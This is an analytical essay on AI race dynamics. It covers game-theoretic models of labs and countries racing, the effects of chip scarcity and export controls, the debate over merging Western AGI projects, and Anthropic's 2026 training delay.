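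In "Racing to the Precipice," teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a smaller lead means less safety. If this is right, an overseer who published every lab's chip count could make the race more dangerous.

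That result depends on teams choosing their safety level once, with no chance to react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low, while the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can be an equilibrium, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

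In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they cannot monitor one another well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. Information about chips is therefore more likely to help if labs can see it quickly and respond.

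### Models that include compute

In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), labs buy compute at a market price and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total performance. Performance grows with compute to the power β, and safety grows with compute to the power α. Higher performance also makes a system harder to keep safe, and a third parameter, θ, sets how much harder.

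If a lab doubles its compute for both purposes, the odds that it avoids causing a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29 percent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Higher chip prices have the opposite effect, so scarce, expensive chips make the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, that is, if growing capability creates safety problems faster than extra compute can solve them. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI.

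Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make disaster as unlikely as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can take more care. But a small subsidy can raise the risk. The result for large subsidies is an argument for concentrating compute, but it assumes that better performance only helps a lab win and does not make the prize larger.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from building AGI, because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if they stopped.

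Giving every firm more resources can lower the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when there are fewer firms than that number, but raises it when there are more. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda as favoring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support them. Limiting chips would therefore be a poor substitute for limiting the number of firms in the race.

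In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race among three labs that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. If the labs use half of their compute for this work, they finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, they would almost stop this work, finishing in 69 months with a 6 percent risk.

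If one lab alone slows to that pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. The risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five.

The starting figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results are useful for comparing policies but not for predicting risk. The results are also sensitive to these figures. For example, if the race at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, it would no longer be an equilibrium for each lab to spend half of its compute on research. Each lab in the model has its own growing supply of chips, so adding a lab takes no chips from the others, and a lab that slows down frees none for them.

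### Two labs and a fixed supply

Labs might instead buy chips from the same factories. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, assumes that chip production takes about two years to expand substantially and that expanding it faster costs much more. Under these assumptions, next year's output is nearly fixed, no matter how much anyone bids.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and factories will add another 20 million over the next year. (The real stock roughly tripled in 2025.) Alder and a rival lab, Birch, each have 2 million, or 10 percent. If every buyer gets new chips in proportion to what it already has, each lab will have 4 million at the end of the year.

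**A lab that breaks from restraint can grow only as fast as it can take chips from others.** Suppose the two labs have agreed to buy only their usual proportion, and Alder breaks the agreement. Other buyers expect to receive 16 million new chips. If Alder outbids them for half, it ends the year with 12 million, six times as many as it started with and three times as many as Birch. Even if it also bought every existing chip that Birch did not own, it would reach a ceiling:

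largest possible growth = growth of the stock × (1 − rival's share) ÷ own share

With these numbers, the ceiling is 2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 18-fold. Contracts and money would stop Alder long before that.

The ceiling limits only chip purchases. If Alder uses half of its chips to serve customers, it can double its research compute at once by turning those customers away. An agreement that relies on slow chip deliveries would therefore have to include monitoring for shifts of chips from customers to research.

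**When chips are scarce, a lab gains from buying early, partly because its purchases leave fewer for its rival.** Suppose each lab's chance of winning the race equals its share of the two labs' chips, which is Jensen and colleagues' rule with β equal to 1. With 4 million chips each, both have a 50 percent chance. If Alder buys another million that would otherwise have gone to buyers other than Birch, its chance rises to 5 in 9, or 56 percent. If that million would otherwise have gone to Birch, Birch is left with 3 million and Alder's chance rises to 5 in 8, or 63 percent, which is more than twice the gain.

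Because output is limited, a lab that waits may find the year's chips already sold. Birch has the same reason to hurry. If each lab buys an extra million chips, their chances stay at 50 percent, other buyers get 2 million fewer chips, and prices rise.

**A lab that pauses speeds up a rival only if the rival gets some of its chips.** Suppose Alder and Birch each hold 10 percent of the chips, and Alder stops developing new models. If Alder keeps its chips to serve customers or study safety, Birch's supply does not change. If Alder gives them up and the remaining buyers share them in proportion to their holdings, Birch gets one in nine, which raises its supply by 11 percent. If Birch outbids everyone else for all of them, its supply doubles.

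Alder still loses time if it pauses, even if it keeps every chip. In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5, which would raise Birch's chance from 50 percent to 71 percent. Customers may also leave Alder for Birch's newer models, giving Birch more money to buy chips. If Alder keeps its chip supply, Birch gains time but not Alder's chips, and Alder can resume with more compute than it had when it stopped.

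### When the labs hold 40 percent each

The same calculations give different results when Alder and Birch each hold 8 million chips, or 40 percent of the total. Other buyers then hold only 4 million and expect to receive 4 million of the new chips.

| | Each lab holds 10% | Each lab holds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per lab after a year, if everyone keeps their share | 4 million | 16 million |
| Alder's chips after it outbids other buyers for half of their new chips | 12 million | 18 million |
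| Alder's growth in that case | 6-fold | 2.25-fold |
| Alder's chips compared with Birch's in that case | 3 times as many | 1.13 times as many |
| Alder's chance of winning if it ends the year with a quarter more chips than planned, taking the extra ones from all other buyers in proportion | 56% | 60% |
| Growth in Birch's supply if Alder gives up its chips and the other buyers share them in proportion | 11% | 67% |

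The larger labs have less to gain from a sudden breakout because they have few other buyers to outbid, so their growth depends mainly on how many chips the factories make. That would make an agreement between them more stable and give an overseer more time to notice a violation.

But larger shares give each lab a stronger incentive to keep chips from its rival. When Alder buys more than planned, two thirds of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to Birch, compared with one ninth when the labs were smaller. Pausing also becomes riskier for a lab that would lose its rented chips during the pause, because its rival is the most likely to rent them next. A rule requiring a large lab to pause would work better if it let the lab keep its chips or barred their owner from renting them to a competitor.

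At the end of 2025 the real labs were closer to the first column, with OpenAI at about 11 percent. But the five largest labs together used more than a third of the operating chips, so each had less room to outbid non-labs than Alder does. In Epoch AI's simplest projection, two labs together reach 80 percent after about five years.

Limits on compute growth also affect how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. A country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than six months. As this time shrinks, the leader would have too little time to respond to cheating, and in Gan's example the agreement could no longer hold after about 19 months.

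Compute that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year. The leading labs have grown this fast by raising their share of the world's AI chips. If a party's share could no longer rise, its compute would grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, and the time to respond would shrink more slowly. A rival that already had as much compute as the leader would be a greater danger, because it could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

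### When progress comes from algorithms

A lab can gain an advantage through better algorithms even when the supply of chips is limited. Suppose Alder and Birch each have 16 million chips, and Alder finds a way to train models with a third as much compute. Alder now has the same three-to-one advantage as in the earlier example, where a smaller Alder outbid other buyers for chips. This time it has bought no chips, so its chip records would look normal.

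Algorithms also change the other incentives. Alder cannot deny Birch an idea by using it first, so it has no reason to buy early, but it does have a reason to keep the idea secret. If Alder pauses and its methods are leaked or published, Birch speeds up even though Alder keeps all its chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan sets the follower's parameters so that 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas. A paused leader then keeps its lead longer, because the follower has fewer new ideas to copy as it gets close.

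A report on AI progress published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, estimates growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. In its simplest model, the effective compute of the largest training run first grows about fivefold a year, then about 2.5-fold a year once the run can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The report estimates that algorithms alone double effective compute about once a year, so they would account for most of the remaining growth.

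Chips still matter for finding new algorithms, because labs test ideas by running experiments. Gan assumes that a lab needs four times as much research compute to work twice as fast, so a lab with three times its rival's chips would progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI systems begin to do most of the research, a small advantage in algorithms could grow quickly without new chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this a software-only intelligence explosion. The more likely such an explosion is, the less a limited supply of chips can stabilize a race.

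### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested some of the behavior these models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which two players act as AI companies. In each round, each player chooses a safe option that moves them forward by 1 or an unsafe one that moves them forward by 1.5. Every unsafe choice raises the chance that the player will lose everything at the end. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead when it ends wins a prize.

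According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's account of pacing, in which the follower always races while the leader may wait. The result also suggests that a rule leaving one lab far behind could make that lab less careful. Language models that played the game used more extreme strategies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human players.

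In the game, a failed gamble ruins only the player who took it, whereas the arguments for restraint in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh depend on a disaster that harms everyone. The game also has no chips to buy. The experiments therefore support the claim that people race when they fall behind, but they do not test how people respond to shared danger or scarce chips.

Models of races between countries also reach different conclusions, largely because they assume different rewards for racing. RAND's model of the race to AGI suggests that countries will continue to have reasons to speed up, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In the second model, a country that races while an equal rival pauses wins 54 percent of the time if technological uncertainty (σ in the model) is 1, and 82 percent if it is 0.1. Nobody knows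 which value is more realistic. A tight supply of chips would probably reduce the advantage of racing, but the model does not include one.

### One project or several

If fewer racers make a race safer, governments might merge the leading projects into one. Armstrong and colleagues thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. By "Western" they mostly mean American, and by "centralizing" they mean having a single project do all the pre-training.

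One argument for merging labs is that a single project could work faster by pooling the chips they now use separately. At the end of 2025, the five largest labs together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, which on Gan's assumption would let a merged project work about 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI. A larger lead over China would give the United States more time to pause when AI became dangerous. The project would have no Western rival to outbid it for chips or overtake it during the pause. It could also protect its models better because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government.

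A commenter on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argues that each extra project adds risk even without racing. The commenter compares building an advanced AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic, so more projects mean more draws. If each of five projects independently had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 41 percent. The commenter thinks that a safe AI built a few months before a dangerous one would offer little protection, because destroying is easier than defending. The commenter also doubts that regulation could control several projects without itself becoming a form of centralization.

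Davidson replied that one responsible project might instead save the rest by finding a reliable way to make AI safe, producing convincing evidence of danger, or showing that careful development can be profitable. With only one project, there would be fewer chances for this to happen. The commenter answered that companies had shared little of their most useful safety research. Davidson expected the benefits of several projects to outweigh the danger in the next few years, but conceded that this could reverse once AI became superhuman.

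The two positions rest partly on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can, so extra teams add danger by making the winner less careful. In Jensen and colleagues' main model, as in the urn argument, every developer can cause one. Merging looks much better under that assumption, especially if the merged project would stop after one successful draw. But the draws may not be independent, since labs use similar methods and may make the same mistakes.

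Hadshar and Davidson object to merging mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist a coup. A government could require the project to share access and accept outside checks, but it could later drop those requirements. Competition among several projects would enforce some of them. A single project would be easy for an overseer to find and count, but the government supervising it might also be running it.

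They also doubt that merging would slow the race with China much. China might merge its own projects or try harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy might slow a merged American project, or pausing it might be politically hard because the government had created it to win. Competition can also encourage safety, because companies scrutinize one another and may want to look more responsible than their rivals.

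Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect is very unclear, but their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good. They say they could be wrong if governments cannot regulate several labs, if China would respond only weakly, or if separate labs cannot protect their models. They also put the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues unintended goals below 10 percent. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for fewer risky projects.

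Some arrangements fall between a single central project and fully independent labs. A central project could do only pre-training and safety testing, then give private companies access to models slightly behind its best to adapt and sell. Several labs could stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. A government could also make the leading lab sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, which would limit its lead without reallocating any chips.

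## What chip shortages, export controls and a delayed run have shown

Three developments in 2026 provided a rough test of the race models. AI chips became scarce and expensive, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese labs' use of them, and Anthropic voluntarily postponed a large training run. The evidence is imperfect because other things changed at the same time and much of it comes from companies with a stake in the outcome.

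### The 2026 shortage

Rents for AI chips normally fall when a newer generation comes out, but in 2026 they rose, even for the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

| Chip and type of rental | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year lease, by June | $1.70 | $2.35 | 38% |
| B200 (a newer chip), by June | $2.63 | $5.10 | 94% |
| H100, trading platform, August to early September | $2.69 | $3.28 | 22% |
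| H100, a cloud company's list price, from October | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| B300 (newer still), the same company's list price, from October | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |

The June prices come from 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a summary of analysts' research. The trading platform is Ornn, and its prices come from 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The list prices are those of the cloud company Nebius, from 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

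These prices rose, but it is less clear by how much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Epoch AI's May estimate of a rise of about 30 percent during the year is a reasonable middle figure. Chips were also hard to get. By June, cloud companies had sold all the capacity they normally rent out on demand, and a buyer of 1,000 chips faced a wait of 12 to 15 months.

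The world's stock of AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in a year, but demand grew faster. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's newest chips went back to renting H100s. Because the shortage came from rising demand rather than a fall in production, it shows how labs behave when chips are hard to get, but not what they would do if a government or a factory cut the supply.

Anthropic was the most visible buyer. Dario Amodei told a developer conference in May that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold yearly rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Growth at that rate triples demand in three months, while the planned 10-fold rate would have raised it about 1.8-fold, so by the end of the quarter demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic had prepared for. The company limited customers' use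 of its models and looked for chips that were already running.

In May 2026, Anthropic found more chips at a competitor when SpaceX agreed to rent it all of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's own AI lab, SpaceXAI, had built. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at the site, a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s. They are equivalent to at least 220,000 H100s, or 18 percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic expected to have them all within the month.

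Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. SpaceX disclosed the terms when it prepared to sell shares to the public, and Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes them. If the fee covered only the chips in Colossus 1, the price would be about $7.80 per chip per hour, more than three times that of a one-year H100 lease in June. The actual price per chip is lower, and how much lower depends on how much of Colossus 2 is included. According to ActuIA, a French AI magazine, a year of payments equals about half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April, a proportion no other single infrastructure deal has recently matched.

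### Whether scarcity restrained labs or hurried them

The shortage held Anthropic back for a few weeks, but customers felt it most directly, through the usage limits. Anthropic told customers that the Colossus chips would go toward serving paying subscribers. The company has not disclosed whether research also lost chips, so the episode can't show whether a shortage slows the development of new models or only their use.

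The race models predict that labs will buy early when supply is tight, because a rival may take the chips if they wait. The size of Anthropic's commitments fits this prediction, as does the long wait for new orders, which sets back any lab that delays. But Anthropic had also made large commitments before prices rose. Its $50 billion data-center program dates from November 2025, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* also lists a $30 billion agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia. A company whose sales triple in a quarter would sign such contracts even if it had no rivals. Anthropic also needed the Colossus chips immediately, so it was not hoarding them.

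The contract also commits Anthropic to less than the full fee of about $45 billion through May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion. Not all of its contracts can be this easy to end. The investors who bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic, for example, are counting on five years of payments.

These terms would matter in a pause. A lab that must pay for its chips whatever happens has a reason to keep using them. A lab that can end its contract in 90 days could save money during a pause by giving up its chips, but their owner could then rent them to a rival. In the fixed-supply calculations, this is the only way a pause directly adds to a rival's chips. SpaceX, whose own lab competes with Anthropic, also has the right to cancel and could take back a sizable part of Anthropic's computing power.

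The prediction that labs will try to keep chips from their rivals did much worse. SpaceX rented a whole data center to a stronger competitor. According to ActuIA's headline, xAI's chips were used at only 11 percent of capacity. If that is right, it would explain the decision better than any theory of racing. A lab without enough customers to fill its chips gains more from $15 billion a year in rent than from slowing a rival slightly. SpaceX was also about to sell shares, and a large contract with a well-known customer would have helped the sale. The models give little weight to such commercial motives, because in them each lab cares mainly about who wins.

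The deal is also an exception to the reassuring result that a lab can grow only as fast as factories deliver chips. Anthropic increased its computing power by nearly a fifth in about a month without waiting for new chips to be made. An agreement that relied on slow deliveries would need to cover transfers of chips already in use.

The user of Colossus 1 changed quickly while its owner stayed the same. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centers gives SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. An overseer with only a registry of owners would have missed the change, and a registry of users that companies updated once a year could have been wrong for months.

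### Controls on Chinese labs

American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese labs could still rent such chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts these rentals. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month that the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

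The rule is too new to have had measurable effects. The older controls on chips and manufacturing equipment have had years to work, and the best public evidence of their result is a study of one site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. Cottier and Bye counted the campus's cooling units in satellite images. They used the units' type, size and number to work out how much heat the units can remove, and therefore how much power the chips can draw. They left out one zone because it had too little cooling for powerful AI chips.

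Four buildings remained, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades in the images suggested that the site was running, though one building was not yet in use. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. Their estimate was 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Only two other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed this site.

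At 30 percent utilization, 81,000 H100e could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is twice the American reporting threshold of 10^26 but less than half the size of Grok 4's run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow about 1.5-fold a year, reaching 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The size of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

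Horinger uses about 2,100 watts for each H100e, two and a half times as much as a server with Nvidia's GB200 chips. China has plenty of electricity, so its larger problem is the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. At 0.76 H100e each, those chips together provide about 40 percent of the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

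Epoch AI attributes much of the shortfall to high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from nearly three times what Huawei gets to about nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

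Estimating how much of this gap comes from the controls requires judgment, because nobody can observe China without them. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. Those chips count as 3 million H100e, nearly twice what China had in operation at the end of 2025. Sales on that scale would have changed China's position within a year, which suggests that the controls limited China more than a lack of money or electricity did.

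### Whether Chinese labs have slowed

A lack of chips does not necessarily slow a lab's progress proportionally. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* in November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, but that its labs lead by only six to nine months. If a lab needs four times the research compute to double its research speed, as Gan assumes, a sevenfold advantage would make American research about 2.6 times as fast, and the lead should grow quickly.

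The American lead has stayed within about a year, so Chinese labs probably get much of their progress by means other than computing power. They can use published methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). Gan's model, in which a follower learns mostly from the leader, fits China better than one in which each side depends on its own chips.

Even so, there are signs of delay. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of a new model at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab that still used Western chips to answer most user requests at the time. In November 2026, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

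Gan assumes that a lab works at half its former speed when it loses three quarters of its research compute. On that assumption, Moonshot's forecast would make sense if it did about three quarters of its research on rented chips abroad. If research speed is instead proportional to compute, losing half would be enough. But the forecast describes the worst case, and the motives of the people who made it are unknown. American labs were making distillation harder at the same time, which could slow Moonshot even if it kept every chip.

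### An independent supply

Export controls also give China a reason to build chips that outsiders cannot withhold. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation. But it also expects them to accept the extra cost of Chinese chips when Western ones are hard to get. If that is right, each tightening of the controls moves some training onto Chinese chips.

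Some Chinese companies say they have begun moving to Chinese AI chips. TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, reports that DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of these chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. In September, Huawei postponed selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand within China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

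SemiAnalysis writes that the Chinese government would probably have paid for a domestic chip supply even without export controls, because it plans for the long term and knows that it needs one. But the controls gave Huawei more customers. Labs that could buy Nvidia chips freely would have little reason to put up with Huawei's software, so Huawei would have fewer users to help it improve.

Outsiders can estimate this supply less precisely. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the high end is about four times the low end. For SpaceXAI, whose chips are mostly in two sites that the company has described in detail, the high end is only about 1.3 times the low end. Horinger was also a favorable case for estimation, because it had large buildings, visible cooling equipment and helpful Huawei documents.

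*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese lab Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. If its chips were as inefficient as Horinger's, the full site would hold nearly 480,000 H100e, about six times as much as Horinger. Yet Epoch AI's search, published four months later, found only two Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Most of Z.ai's site may still have been empty, the report may have exaggerated, or the search may have missed the site. An overseer would need to know which explanation is right to rule out a secret run of Grok 4's size, which needs about 200,000 H100e for 100 days.

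The rule on remote access makes this problem worse in one respect. When Moonshot trains on Nvidia chips in a foreign data center, the data center's owner has records of how many chips Moonshot uses and for how long, and a government friendly to the United States can ask for them. When Moonshot moves to Chinese chips in China, no such company or government is involved. A license requirement could instead give officials more information as long as the United States grants licenses, because they would learn from each application who wants the chips and how many. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without this kind of check on customers.

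Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what an overseer wants. Limits on Chinese computing power lengthen the American lead and give American labs more room to slow down. But a future agreement with China would depend on counting Chinese chips, and the controls are moving more of them into a supply chain that bypasses TSMC, Nvidia and foreign cloud companies. For now, the delay to China seems to be the larger effect, because Huawei makes so few chips that China could hide only a modest amount of computing power. This will change if Chinese production grows as fast from 2028 as Dylan Patel expects.

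In the race experiments, players who fell behind took more risks, so labs that fall behind because of the controls might cut back on safety testing. Nobody has measured whether this has happened, and the reports from China, which concern chips, spending and release dates, contain no evidence either way.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic planned to begin pre-training its next model in November 2026. On November 30, in the essay that also proposed legislation, Amodei announced that the company had delayed this until January, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security that protects its parameters from theft. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will wait longer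 if necessary.

Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. The company had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

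Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Six weeks can shrink to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep running experiments, improving algorithms and using the best model they already have to help with the work. What they lose is the extra help that the new model would have given during those weeks. If the new model made research faster by a fraction g, the delay would cost:

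days lost = 42 × g ÷ (1 + g)

In this calculation, which is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, a loss of 2 to 3 days corresponds to a model that speeds up research by 5 to 8 percent compared with its predecessor. If the new model made research 25 percent faster, the loss would be about 8 days, and if it doubled the speed, the loss would be 21 days. The full 42 days would be lost only if all research stopped.

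The estimate therefore depends mainly on how much each new model speeds up research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. If successive models caused much of that change, one more generation might speed up research by more than 8 percent, and the estimated loss of 2 or 3 days would be too low. Even then, the loss would be unlikely to approach six weeks.

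The way a lab divides its chips supports the same conclusion. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If Anthropic divides its chips similarly, postponing one pre-training run leaves about nine tenths of its research compute unaffected.

### Waiting before using a new model

In the same model, the 14-day wait matters more than a six-week delay, because Anthropic would repeat it for every leading AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table compares their results with Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

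| Wait before a new model may help with research | AI does all AI research (Lifland) | AI does nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 times the length of the wait, and a 14-day wait by about 2.6 times. They attribute this modest effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's results come from the same model as theirs, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

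In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not gain that much. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which AI begins to improve itself and reaches dangerous levels after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and Häggström finds the offer wholly inadequate.

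Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay is a large part of a lead of a few months, so Anthropic could lose its place among the leading labs. But the delay gives the world little extra time before AI becomes dangerous, because the other labs and most of Anthropic keep working.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that companies can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. Export controls bear on this disagreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier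 Essay*, Amodei holds that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is six to nine months, it is long enough for several six-week delays but not for a slowdown of years.

### What the delay cost, and whether it was real

Race models usually assume that a lab is worse off if it holds back. In June 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). That month the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive (quoted in Willison 2026). Ball was discussing finished models that companies could not sell. Postponing the start of a run costs less, since the company has not yet paid for it and the model's sales period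 shifts with the release date. Anthropic loses revenue from such a delay only if rivals release better models in the meantime.

The shortage probably made the delay cheaper as well, because Anthropic was short of chips for its customers and could use the idle ones to serve them. Patel reports that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos models used 200 megawatts. If the postponed run would have used the same amount, and the company earned its best reported revenue of $50 million per megawatt per year, six weeks of serving customers would bring in as much as $1.2 billion. The next model's run may well need more chips than Mythos did. Because Anthropic had other uses for its chips, it also had no reason to release them to a rival, so the pause did not add to anyone else's supply.

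Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of rules that would also bind competitors, or to something unrelated, but the rise does not support the idea that a public company cannot afford to wait six weeks.

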